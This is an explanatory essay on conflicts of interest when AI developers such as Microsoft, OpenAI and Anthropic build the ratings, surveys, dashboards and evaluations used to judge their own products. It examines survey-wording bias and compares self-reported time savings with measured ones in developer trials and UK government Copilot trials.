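# Conflicts of interest when AI developers measure their own systems

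## What developer-built instruments measure and where a conflict of interest enters

AI developers do much of the measurement that other people use to judge their products. A developer here means any company that builds or sells an AI system, including one that builds its product on another company's model. The developer usually supplies the rating buttons under each answer, the short questionnaires that appear during use, the dashboards that show customers how many hours the software saved, and many of the tests whose scores are published with a new model. Each of these is an instrument, meaning a fixed procedure that turns the behaviour or use of an AI system into a reported result. Customers use such results when deciding whether to renew contracts, developers use them when deciding whether to release models, and policymakers cite them. Since the developer gains when the results look good,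 it has a conflict of interest, whether or not that interest has ever affected a result.

### Four families of instrument

Rating buttons, the simplest of these instruments, let users give an answer a thumbs up or thumbs down. Microsoft turns these clicks into a "satisfaction rate" for Copilot, its assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. The rate is the share of ratings over the previous 28 days that were thumbs up, and it appears only when at least five people have given a total of at least 30 ratings. Managers at the customer company see it, and Microsoft suggests that high satisfaction together with high usage can "help validate a Copilot investment". Ratings can also go to the developer. Anthropic's *Manage user feedback settings on Team and Enterprise plans* describes the thumbs on its assistant Claude as feedback that users submit to Anthropic, where a product team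 can use it to decide what to fix.

An in-product survey is a short questionnaire shown to people inside the AI product while they are using it. It collects opinions and summarizes them as averages or percentages. OpenAI's *Managing impact surveys in Admin Console* describes a survey in which ChatGPT users at a customer company answer questions about their productivity and the hours they save each week, and the company's administrators see the totals. In Anthropic's *Create surveys for your organization*, the administrator chooses the audience and dates, can change the questions, and receives the answers, while Anthropic commits to looking at them only as needed to run the service. In both cases, the likely reader of the results will have a say in whether the customer keeps paying for the product.

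Usage dashboards start from logs. OpenAI's workspace analytics for ChatGPT mostly report raw counts, such as active users and messages sent. Microsoft multiplies logged actions by fixed amounts of time to estimate how long Copilot helped employees. It calls the result "assisted hours" and converts it into money at a default rate of $72 an hour. Microsoft says its Copilot dashboard is for organisational leaders, technology decision makers and managers.

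A model evaluation tests the AI model itself, often before release. It uses tasks, instructions to the model, settings and a scoring rule to produce a score. That score usually measures something more specific than the headline claim suggests. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, trace the claim that OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 0.994 on the mathematics benchmark MATH (a shared set of test tasks) to its accuracy on one part of one version of that benchmark, as reported by one organisation. A company's safety board may use such a score to decide on a release, a buyer to compare products, and a regulator to judge whether a system is acceptable. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) point out in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that the same evaluations serve as marketing, as a tool of governance and as evidence for or against new regulation.

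Many public test scores come from outsiders rather than developers. Reuel and colleagues collected about 102,000 results and found that 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark had been reported by only one party, often an outsider. Results from the developer alone made up 15.1% for agentic benchmarks, which test models on multi-step tasks, and only 0.8% for safety benchmarks. The first three families differ because they depend on important records of use that outsiders seldom see. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, by Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, cites a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that found that testing before release had become increasingly sophisticated while monitoring after release remained underdeveloped.

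### Five decisions a designer controls

Whoever builds an instrument has to settle five things, and none of them has a neutral setting.

1. What to ask or test. This covers the statements in a survey, the actions that a dashboard counts and the tasks in a model evaluation.
2. Whom to include. A survey can go to everyone with a licence or only to people who opened the product this month. Rating buttons include whoever feels like clicking. For a model evaluation, the equivalent choice is which languages, professions and kinds of request the tasks represent.
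3. When to measure. OpenAI schedules its own surveys for 120 and 240 days after a customer sets up its workspace. Its reason is that teams will by then have settled habits and had training.
4. How to score. Suppose that users give 80 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down across 10,000 answers. Divide by all ratings, as Microsoft does, and satisfaction is 80%. Divide by all answers, and users praised 0.8% of them. Both figures are correct.
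5. What to publish. This includes which results appear at all and how much detail comes with them. Reuel and colleagues looked at 180 pairings of a model and a benchmark for which both the developer and an outsider had reported scores. The developers' reports gave none of the basic settings that another person would need to rerun the test. The outsiders' reports were hardly models of openness either, and gave 16.6% of them.

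The five decisions can be split between parties. A customer who launches one of OpenAI's surveys chooses its name and start date but cannot change the questions or answer choices. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), which is about model testing, separates authority over an evaluation's design (its targets, tasks, metrics and scoring) from control of the infrastructure it runs on, and treats taking part in an evaluation as less than either. By that distinction, OpenAI's customer only takes part. Anthropic's survey gives the customer much more authority over the design, though many administrators will presumably keep the default questions.

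### What a reported result consists of

A simple sum shows how these decisions reach the final number:

reported result = true value + wording error + selection error + scoring error + random error

The true value is what the instrument is supposed to measure, such as the average number of hours per week that an assistant actually saves. Wording error comes from the question or, in a model evaluation, from the choice of tasks and instructions. Selection error arises when the people or cases in the data differ from those the result is supposed to describe. Scoring error enters between the raw record and the published figure, through a formula, a conversion to another scale or a fault in the logging. Random error arises because another sample of the same kind of people, on another day, would have produced a slightly different result.

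Only random error shrinks as the sample grows. If individual answers have a standard deviation of σ, the random error in an average of n independent answers is typically about σ/√n, so collecting a hundred times as many answers makes it ten times smaller. The errors from wording, selection and scoring do not depend on n. If a question is leading, putting it to ten thousand people does not remove its effect on the average answer. An error that pushes results in one direction and does not shrink with more data is called a bias.

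In an invented example, the true saving is 2 hours a week, and wording, selection and scoring add 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3 hours. The survey's results will then centre on 3.6 hours however many people answer. If σ is 5 hours, a survey of 25 people has a 95% margin of error of about 2 hours either way, so its range, from 1.6 to 5.6, still includes the true value. A survey of 2,500 people has a margin of 0.2 hours, so its range, from 3.4 to 3.8, excludes the true value. The larger survey looks much more authoritative, and a reader who trusts its margin of error will be more confident in a wrong estimate.

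Microsoft's threshold for its satisfaction rate is a real example of the same limit. With 30 independent ratings, 80% of them positive, the margin of random error is about 14 percentage points either way. The margin is probably wider when only five people supply the ratings, since one person's ratings tend to be similar. Raising the threshold to 3,000 ratings would fix that, but the rate would still leave out people who never click.

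The sum is a simplification. Its terms can interact, for example if the people who choose to answer a survey are also the most inclined to agree with its statements. They can also be negative and partly cancel out. Timing has no separate term because it works mainly through selection. A survey at day 120 reaches only the people still using the product. Publication acts after the sum is complete and can turn random error into bias. If a developer runs five equally good versions of a test, each subject only to random error, and reports the best result, the published figure will on average exceed the truth by nearly 1.2 times the typical random error of a single run.

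### Conflict of interest as a fact about incentives

Whoever makes a judgement has a conflict of interest if they gain from one outcome of it, whether or not the judgement is distorted. In a 2009 book from the National Academies, a committee of the US Institute of Medicine defined a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest, such as money, will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one, such as the welfare of patients. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* states that a conflict exists without anyone having to do anything in particular, and the University of New Mexico tells its staff that a finding of conflict does not imply unethical conduct. For an AI developer that measures its own product, the primary interest is an accurate result, and the secondary interests are sales, renewals, permission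 to release and lighter regulation.

Secondary interests can affect a result even when nobody cheats. A team building a survey for an AI assistant might ask about benefits because customers want to know about them, and wait a few months before surveying users because beginners have not yet learned to use the product. It might put the survey inside the product to reach users, drop half-finished responses, as many survey researchers would, and lead the announcement with the clearest finding. A reasonable colleague would approve each step, but several of them could raise the reported benefit, and the team has little reason to check which ones do.

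Uneven checking may do more damage than any single choice. Suppose an instrument contains ten honest mistakes, five that each raise the result by a point and five that each lower it by a point, so that they cancel out. The team searches for errors when a figure is disappointing, and finds four of the five mistakes that lowered the result. It checks less carefully when a figure is pleasing, and catches only one of the five that raised it. The result is now biased upward by three points, even though every correction fixed a real mistake.

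In its documentation, Microsoft discloses two faults in its assisted-hours figures, one affecting data from September 6 to November 3, 2025 and the other from June 1, 2025 to February 18, 2026. Both made the figures too low, which counts against the idea that a developer's errors always flatter its product. But this is also what one would expect if low figures attract more scrutiny than high ones, and two cases are far too few to tell which interpretation is right.

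Abdu and Jacobs observe that new benchmarks appear constantly, with little consensus about which evaluation suits which purpose, so companies can choose among them strategically. How often companies do so is a separate, empirical question. Gasser and colleagues see a deeper problem, which is that the same competitive pressures shape both the models and the tests, so a developer that honestly improves its scores may still be improving little else.

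### First, second and third parties

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, places evaluations on a spectrum of independence. In a first-party evaluation, the developer evaluates its own system. In a second-party evaluation, the developer pays a contractor to do it. In a third-party evaluation, the evaluator has no commercial tie to the developer.

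The labels describe who does the measuring but not how much the evaluator can see. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside evaluators can only send requests to a model and read its replies. Some arrangements also fit more than one category. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports that in September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to taking independent evaluators into their companies with privileges close to an employee's. This arrangement lets the evaluators see more but also makes them more dependent on the companies.

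A customer that runs a developer's survey on its own staff is hard to place on the spectrum. It does not sell the product, but the manager who bought 5,000 licences may want favourable results as much as the developer does.

### Why developers measure their own products

The most obvious reason developers build these instruments themselves is that they hold the data. Clicks, logs and conversations pass through their systems, and sharing them with outsiders would expose what users typed. Much of the instruments' design concerns privacy. Microsoft hides figures for groups below a minimum size. OpenAI keeps individual survey responses off its dashboard and includes names in exported files only if the customer has enabled that setting.

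Developers also know their products in detail, which helps them define what counts as use. Microsoft counts an automatically generated summary as a use of Copilot only if somebody viewed it, and it counts a meeting once when the same person summarises it during the call and opens the recap afterwards. An outsider working from raw logs could easily get both wrong, which would inflate the total.

Developer-built instruments can also provide measurements quickly and with little effort from customers. When Microsoft (2026) announced the satisfaction rate on March 10, it promised figures going back to December 16, 2025, with no action needed from customers. No outside survey could have recovered those months. A team that changes its product every week needs measurements at about that pace, which is part of the reason *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) treats developer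 testing and independent evaluation as different jobs and calls both necessary. Developers also need outside evaluators because, as Longpre and colleagues note, developers cannot find every critical flaw themselves, particularly when people use a system in settings its makers never considered.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) grants that the evaluations some AI companies have published of their own models are often sophisticated and transparent. But it argues that a company cannot credibly evaluate its own product, just as it cannot audit its own accounts or approve its own drugs. The comparison is good, but it supports a narrower conclusion. Companies draw up their own accounts, and an outside auditor examines them. Drug firms run trials of their own drugs, and a regulator decides whether to approve them. By that analogy, developers would keep measuring their own products, and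 somebody outside would need enough access to check the work.

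## How the wording of survey questions shapes the answers

OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic all publish the survey questions they supply to customers, so outsiders can check the wording without special access. Nearly all of those questions concern benefits. Decades of experiments on survey wording give a rough idea of how much this focus could affect the answers, although most dealt with politics and public life rather than software.

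### Three sets of questions

OpenAI asks employees at companies that use ChatGPT Enterprise six survey questions. Two are about productivity and hours saved, and the other four are statements that users rate by how far they agree. OpenAI's help page lists the questions but not the answer choices, which administrators can preview in their console. The survey for ChatGPT Edu, the version for schools and universities, replaces the statements about new tasks and customer service with ones about learning and creativity.

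Microsoft recommends four statements about Copilot and scores the answers from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 100 ("strongly agree"). Anthropic supplies four default questions about Claude, three of which call for a written answer.

| Subject | OpenAI (ChatGPT Enterprise) | Microsoft (Copilot) | Anthropic (Claude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | How ChatGPT "has impacted" it | "I am more productive" | No item |
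| Time | Hours a week it "helps you save" | Copilot lets me finish tasks faster | "What (if anything)" Claude changed about the time a task took |
| Quality | ChatGPT "has improved" it | Copilot "helps improve" it | How the user could tell the outcome "was better" |
| Experience of work | More satisfaction | Less mental effort on dull tasks | No item |
| New or better uses | New tasks; better service to customers | No item | One use that a teammate should copy |
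| Dependence | No item | No item | What would "break or slow down first" without Claude |
| Errors, checking and other costs | No separate item | No separate item | No separate item |

Microsoft's approach to editing falls between OpenAI's fixed questions and Anthropic's editable ones. In Viva Glint, its tool for employee surveys, Microsoft requires the four core statements to keep their exact wording but offers additional optional questions. For Viva Pulse, a tool for shorter surveys, Microsoft's *Measure Copilot sentiment to change manage and scale Copilot adoption* (2026) announced plans for templates that customers could edit fully.

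### Statements that all point one way

All four of Microsoft's statements and all four of OpenAI's describe an improvement. Some people tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, which survey researchers call acquiescence. When every statement is favourable, their agreement counts as praise for the product.

Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, cite more than a hundred studies that found acquiescence and describe three explanations with some support. The first is that some people agree because they are polite and dislike friction. The second is that some assume the researcher believes the statement, and defer. The third is that some are saving effort, since people who answer quickly tend to look for reasons why a statement is true rather than false. Deference seems especially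 likely at work, where employees may think a company that paid for Copilot would like to hear that it helps.

Suppose that employees are evenly split on whether Copilot makes them more productive, and that 15% of them, drawn equally from both camps, agree with any statement. Those 15% and half of the remaining 85% agree with "When using Copilot I am more productive", for a total of 57.5%. If the statement is reversed, 57.5% agree that Copilot does not make people more productive. Only 42.5% disagree, so a reader would conclude that 42.5% hold the positive view, 15 points fewer than in the first survey, even though nobody's opinion has changed.

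More generally, let p be the share of people who hold the positive view and a the share who agree with any statement. Agreement with the positive statement is then a + (1 − a)p, which overstates true support by a(1 − p). The error is largest when few people like the product. If a is 15%, true support of 90% is measured as 91.5%, but true support of 20% is measured as 32%.

The invented 15% is close to what one well-known experiment found. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) describes how Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked one group whether they agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness. They gave a comparable group the same statement with the two causes swapped. In the first group, 59.6% agreed with the original statement, and in the second, 43.2% disagreed with the reversed one. The two shares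 would have been equal if wording made no difference. On the simple model above, the gap of 16.4 points is the share of people who agree with anything, and true opinion was close to evenly split.

The US General Social Survey ran a related experiment in 1974 and 1982, with about 700 people for each version. Schuman and Scott report in *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (1988) that 47.0% of people in 1974 agreed that most men are better suited emotionally for politics than most women. When interviewers instead offered a choice between men, women and both equally, 33.1% chose men. The figures in 1982 were 37.7% and 24.4%. Acquiescence may not account for the whole gap, because the second version also reminded people that they could answer "equally suited". Both causes could raise Microsoft's figures, since its statement about productivity does not mention that Copilot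 might make no difference.

Saris and colleagues wanted to know how well agree-disagree items capture what individual people think. They compared them with item-specific questions, whose answers describe the thing in question directly, such as "never" to "always" for how often something happens. In four experiments within the European Social Survey, people answered questions in one form and then, usually about an hour later, in another form that depended on a random split. From the correlations between answers, the researchers estimated each question's quality:

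quality = reliability × validity

Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that is not random error. Validity is the share of this non-random variation that comes from people's opinions rather than their habits in using the scale.

For three questions about admitting immigrants, five-point agree-disagree items had an average quality of about 0.5 across 23 countries. The item-specific versions scored 0.85 to 0.89 in the main interview and about 0.76 when people answered them later. One of the agree-disagree items had a reliability of 0.92 and a validity of 0.55, which multiply to a quality of 0.51. People answered it consistently, but their answers partly reflected how they respond to such scales. In another experiment, quality was 0.44 to 0.47 with five answer options and fell to 0.21 to 0.32 with eleven.

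These differences are large, but they do not show that agree-disagree items bias answers in anyone's favor. If wording raised everybody's answer by the same amount, quality would not change. Evidence about the direction of the error has to come from experiments like the one on crime.

Disagreement is also hard to interpret. Someone who disagrees with "When using Copilot I am more productive" may be as productive as before, or less so. Both people score 0 or 25 on Microsoft's scale, depending on how strongly they disagree. An item-specific question could distinguish them by offering answers from "lowers my productivity a lot" through "makes no difference" to "raises it a lot". One of Microsoft's optional Glint questions, about how valuable Copilot is to daily work, comes close, but its answers start at "not at all valuable", so it has no answer for people whom Copilot slows down.

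Usability researchers have found little evidence that all-positive questionnaires bias answers. *When designing usability questionnaires, does it hurt to be positive?* (2011) compared a standard questionnaire that mixes positive and negative statements with an all-positive version. Two experiments, with 161 and 213 participants and eleven websites in total, found no evidence that response bias differed between the versions. MeasuringU, a usability research company, concludes that such bias is small at most, and that mixing in negative statements does more harm because users misread them. Similarly, in an experiment by Saris and colleagues, two statements about doctors had a quality of about 0.2 when they contained "rarely", against nearly 0.4 when they contained "usually".

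Saris and colleagues point out another drawback of mixing positive and negative statements. Someone who clicks "agree" four times scores 75 on Microsoft's scale. If two of the statements were negative and scored in reverse, the same person would score 50, which looks more moderate but is no better as a record of what the person thinks.

Experiments of that size could miss a modest effect, but the usability results suggest that 16 points is too high a guess for people who use an AI assistant every day and have definite views on it. That may not hold for employees who have barely tried it. In surveys described by Kalton and Schuman, 30% of people gave an opinion on proposed laws that hardly anyone had heard of, but 10% or fewer did when there was an explicit "no opinion" option.

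### Questions that take a benefit for granted

The wording of a question can treat something as already settled. In its opening question, Anthropic asks users to name their most valuable recent use of Claude, and then how they could tell that Claude had improved the outcome. A user whose outcome was no better has no natural way to reply. Similarly, the question about losing access to Claude presupposes that something would break or slow down.

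Anthropic's question about time is much more neutral. The words "(if anything)" make it easy to answer that nothing changed, and "change" does not imply a direction. But the question is only about "the work you described", which is the user's most valuable recent task. If Claude saved an hour on that task and nothing on nine others, the user will report the hour. An administrator who treats the answers as typical of all tasks will overestimate the savings.

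Microsoft's optional questions contain a small asymmetry. Employees can say what barriers "if any" they face and what concerns "if any" they have. The matching question about benefits, "In what ways does Copilot benefit you at work?", leaves out "if any", though the phrase would be easy to add.

OpenAI's question about hours presupposes that ChatGPT saves time, though a suitable list of answers can repair this. OpenAI's *Impact survey template* (2025), a separate questionnaire that customers can send out themselves, uses the same question and offers both "0 hours" and "Has increased my time", with space to explain. Those options matter. Suppose that half of a company's users save two hours a week and the other half lose one. The average saving is half an hour. If the lowest available answer were zero, the survey would report an average of one hour, even if everybody answered as accurately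 as they could. (Whether people can estimate such hours accurately is another question.)

Even the order of the options can change a numerical answer. Kalton and Schuman describe an experiment on family income, which people presumably know better than how many hours a program saves them. When interviewers started at $5,000 and worked up until the person said no, 37.5% reported an income of at least $15,000. When they started at $25,000 and worked down until the person said yes, 63.7% reported at least $15,000.

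According to Kalton and Schuman, changing "Do you favour X?" to "Do you favour or oppose X?" generally makes only a small difference to the answers, while spelling out a real alternative often makes a large one. OpenAI's Edu survey asks "How strongly do you agree or disagree", so the words "or disagree" probably have little effect on the answers. The survey could offer a real alternative by asking whether ChatGPT saves time overall or whether checking its answers uses up the time it saves.

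### Costs that nobody asks about

None of the three question sets has a separate question about mistakes in the AI's output or the time people spend correcting them. Anthropic says its surveys are a way to learn what gets in users' way, but none of its four default questions covers that.

People seldom volunteer answers that a questionnaire leaves out. In another of Schuman and Presser's experiments, some people chose what they most wanted in a job from a list of five things, and others answered in their own words. Nearly 60% of the second group's answers fell outside the five categories. For example, about 15% of that group mentioned pleasant work, and about 15% mentioned working conditions. Only 1% of people who saw the list gave an answer that was not on it. A survey with four statements about benefits could miss a common complaint in the same way.

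Written answers leave more room for complaints. Anthropic's format allows them, although its questions mostly invite success stories. OpenAI's 2025 template includes a question about concerns and barriers, with options such as data security and lack of trust in results, but the survey built into ChatGPT does not. Microsoft offers optional questions about barriers and concerns. Until recently, its Copilot dashboard showed only average scores from Viva Pulse surveys. In July 2026, Microsoft's *Measure Copilot sentiment in the Copilot Dashboard with Viva Pulse* (2026) announced that the dashboard would also show written answers and fuller breakdowns.

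One of Microsoft's privacy rules could unintentionally hide poor results. The dashboard withholds survey results if the number of favourable answers to a question is below the minimum group size, and Microsoft lists no matching rule for unfavourable answers. With a minimum of ten, a team of 40 would see its results if 32 people answered favourably, but not if only eight did.

Customers also write one-sided questions. For its trial of Copilot, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency included the answer "Copilot has added time to this activity", and let managers rate the effect on their team's work from "negative" to "positive". Both improve on the developers' questions. But the agency also presented ten statements, all favourable, including that Copilot had been "a net positive". One-sided lists may come as much from habit as from any wish to sell software, though a government trying out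 a product might also hope that the trial goes well.

### How to test the wording

A split-ballot experiment, which gives different wordings to random halves of a sample, would show how much wording affects the answers to a particular survey. Half the employees could rate "When using Copilot I am more productive", and the other half "When using Copilot I am no more productive than without it". The second statement has to be the exact opposite of the first. If it said "less productive", people for whom Copilot makes no difference could reasonably disagree with both. The researcher then compares the share who agree with the first statement to the share who disagree with the second. Because the halves are random, a gap too large to be random error must come from the wording.

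The number of answers needed for each version is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of announcing a difference when none exists, and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the given size. For a 10-point gap, from 50% to 60%, the formula gives about 385, and a slightly more exact version gives about 390. The experiment therefore needs some 780 answers in total. The 15-point gap in the earlier example would need only about 175 per version, while a gap of 5 points would need nearly 1,600.

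OpenAI or Microsoft could easily collect that many answers, but a company with 200 employees could not. OpenAI's customers also cannot vary the questions in its survey. A large customer of Anthropic could probably run the experiment itself by randomly splitting its staff into two groups and sending each a different survey.

Kalton and Schuman note that split-ballot experiments show whether answers depend on the wording but usually cannot identify the best wording, because there is no outside record to check an opinion against. Some of the gap might also come from people misreading the negative statement. A third group with an item-specific question would help to separate confusion from acquiescence, but it would require another 390 answers.

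### Why developers keep their questions fixed and positive

Fixed questions make results comparable. Microsoft keeps its four core statements identical so that customers can compare themselves with others, and to preserve the relationship between survey answers and the work patterns its software logs. Even Saris and colleagues, who advise against agree-disagree items, accept that a survey with years of data from such items may have to keep using them, because new questions would break the series.

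The General Social Survey experiment supports this defence for trends. Between 1974 and 1982, the share of people saying that men were better suited to politics fell by 9.3 points in the agree-disagree version and by 8.7 points in the other version. A company that repeats the same slanted question every quarter can learn whether opinion is improving, even if the measured level is always too high. Schuman and Scott caution that not every wording effect will be this stable.

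Comparisons between teams are riskier. In 1974, people with less than twelve years of schooling and those with more than twelve differed by 18 points on the agree-disagree version and by 5 points on the version that offered a choice. In 1982, the gaps were 30 and 13 points. Much of the apparent difference between the groups therefore depended on the form of the question. A company that compares its warehouse staff with its lawyers on Microsoft's four statements could be misled in the same way.

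Anthropic's questions make more sense as a search for good practices. A manager who wants to spread useful techniques has good reason to ask for one that a teammate should copy, and doesn't need a representative answer. The answers become misleading only if someone presents these best cases as evidence of the average benefit.

OpenAI's *Workspace analytics for ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* describes its survey results as suitable for "directional analysis" and says they are not a causal measure of return on investment. That is a fair description, although the dashboard reports the share of respondents who see a positive impact, which is the kind of figure that acquiescence inflates. Microsoft is less cautious in its guide to the Glint survey, which says that the four core statements help to establish Copilot's return on investment. Four favourable statements cannot do that by themselves, because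 they record whether employees think Copilot helps them and do not measure what it costs or how the same work would have gone without it.

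## Self-reported time savings compared with measured time

A question about hours seems more objective than a request to agree that Copilot makes people productive. But when OpenAI asks employees how many hours a week ChatGPT saves them, the answer is a difference between two amounts of time:

hours saved = time the work would have taken without AI − time it took with AI

Employees who report how much time an AI assistant saves them have only experienced doing the task with the assistant, so they have to imagine how long it would have taken without it. This presumably gets harder the longer they have worked with an assistant.

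AI also changes which tasks people take on. METR, a US nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, points out that people reporting time savings may be thinking of either the tasks they would have done anyway or the tasks they actually did with AI. To adapt METR's example, suppose that someone spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and that AI makes no difference to the rest of their work. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 36 + 4 × 30 = 156 hours, so they could honestly report saving 116 hours. They could also honestly report saving nothing, because they would never have built the website by hand.

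Epoch AI, a research group, studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It had AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need for each contribution without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the estimate for one contributor's work in a single day exceeded 24 hours in 8% of cases, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built things differently.

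### METR's trials with software developers

A randomised trial can compare measured times for tasks done with and without AI, so nobody has to guess how long a task would have taken without it. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers chose 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had cut their time by about 20%.

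These results come from developers who used tools that are now long out of date and who knew their projects unusually well. The gap between the time savings they believed they had and the measured ones is still relevant, because they had just done the work and had kept track of their time.

METR (2026) has since reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new recruits, the estimate was a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

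Yet METR thinks the true gain was probably larger. Participants had to be willing to do half their tasks without AI, and more developers than before refused. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

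Withholding tasks from a trial can greatly change the measured time savings. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours without AI, and AI shortens three of them to one hour each. The total falls from 40 hours to 31, or by 22.5%. If the developer withholds two of those three tasks, the measured total falls from 32 hours to 29, or by about 9%.

Some developers were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers abandon the slowest tasks, the average time without AI looks too short. Some developers also worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long the first task had taken.

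Most of these errors made AI look less useful than it was. They will probably get worse as AI improves, because the people who gain most from AI are the least willing to give it up.

The developers could tell, to some extent, which tasks AI would help with. Using data from the second trial, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speed-up across all tasks. For tasks that developers had expected AI to make substantially faster, the estimate was higher but still modest, at 12%.

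METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) describes a pilot in which every participant used AI and had eight hours to speed up the same program, a script for giving an AI model further training. Participants were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or its older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold gain. Because the task was fixed, participants could not withhold tasks from the study. But the pilot compares two AI models on a single task, so it does not measure how much either one helps compared with no AI.

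### Speed and value

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. It asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI, and the median answer was a threefold gain in speed. It also asked three differently worded questions about value, meaning how much more they were producing that they, their team or their leadership would care about. The median answers to those questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

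The value questions included how many months respondents would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many equally skilled people without AI their team would have to hire to replace them. These questions are harder to answer than a question about speed, but METR considers them closer to what survey designers usually want to know. The person with the website could report a nearly fourfold gain in speed, but if the website mattered little, the value of that week's work hardly changed.

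Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, points out that this does not mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. Kwa estimates that if the new code is as good as the old, AI coding tools have more than doubled a researcher's total output, though some colleagues at METR disagree.

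When one employee saves time, another may also have more work to do. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but the firms' software output did not rise to match. After firms adopted AI agents, code reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. A programmer at such a firm could correctly report saving five hours a week while colleagues spent extra time checking the code.

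METR has doubts about its respondents' numbers. It looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. Two of them had public work it could inspect, and it concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave lower value estimates than any other group. METR weakly favours the explanation that its staff knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement and corrected for it. They may also have overcorrected, or AI may help less with their work.

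Respondents estimated that AI had already raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025. METR's first trial, under way at that time, found that AI slowed developers down. The trial measured time rather than value and involved different people, so both results could be true, but the difference is a reason to be cautious about the figures for 2026.

### Copilot in the British government

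The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports on a trial in which 20,000 employees of 12 public bodies had Copilot licences from October to December 2024. The evaluators received 7,115 survey responses. Users chose a range for the time they saved each day, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The evaluators took the middle of each range, counted the top one as 60 minutes, and calculated an average of 26 minutes a day. The trial had no comparison group, so this figure depends entirely on users' own estimates. Counting the top range as 60 minutes lowered the average, because everyone who chose that range claimed to save more than an hour.

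Two of the 12 bodies also published their own evaluations. For *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), the Department for Work and Pensions surveyed 1,716 staff with Copilot and 2,535 without it about the time they spent each day on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails. The evaluators calculated the time saved by comparing the two groups, so users did not have to imagine working without Copilot. But the times were self-reported, and the department had not assigned licences at random. Staff with Copilot had volunteered or had the backing of colleagues, and they were much keener on AI than staff without it.

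The evaluators adjusted for such differences statistically. The estimated saving was 10 to 12 minutes before they adjusted for people's interest in AI, and 19 minutes after. The department explains the increase by suggesting that enthusiasts might spend longer on these tasks without Copilot. That may be true, but the department asked people about their initial interest only after they had used Copilot, and the experience may have affected their memory.

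The Department for Work and Pensions describes the 19 minutes as a daily saving across eight tasks, but 19 is also the average of its estimates for the individual tasks, which range from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 minutes for finding information. Those estimates add up to 155 minutes, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that only 30% of users, when asked directly, reported saving more than an hour a day. The 19 minutes therefore cannot serve as a check on the 26-minute saving reported in the larger trial.

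The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) relied mainly on diaries. For a week in November 2024, staff recorded each task they did with Copilot, how long it took, and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The department analysed 300 diaries from among about 1,000 licence holders. If staff had not used Copilot's output, or had done a task only because they had Copilot, the evaluators counted the time spent as a loss instead of accepting the claimed saving.

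The evaluators then watched six Copilot users and five non-users do short assigned tasks. An analyst scored the results without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Saving in diaries | Saving after adjustment | Observed users compared with non-users | Quality out of 5, with and without Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising research or reports | 1.6 hours | 0.8 hours | 29 minutes faster | 4 and 3 |
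| Writing an email | 0.2 hours | 0.2 hours | 13 seconds faster | 4.7 and 3.5 |
| Presentations | 0.8 hours | None | 8 minutes faster | 1 and 2 |
| Data analysis | 2 hours | 0.6 hours | 4 minutes slower | 1.5 and 2.7 |

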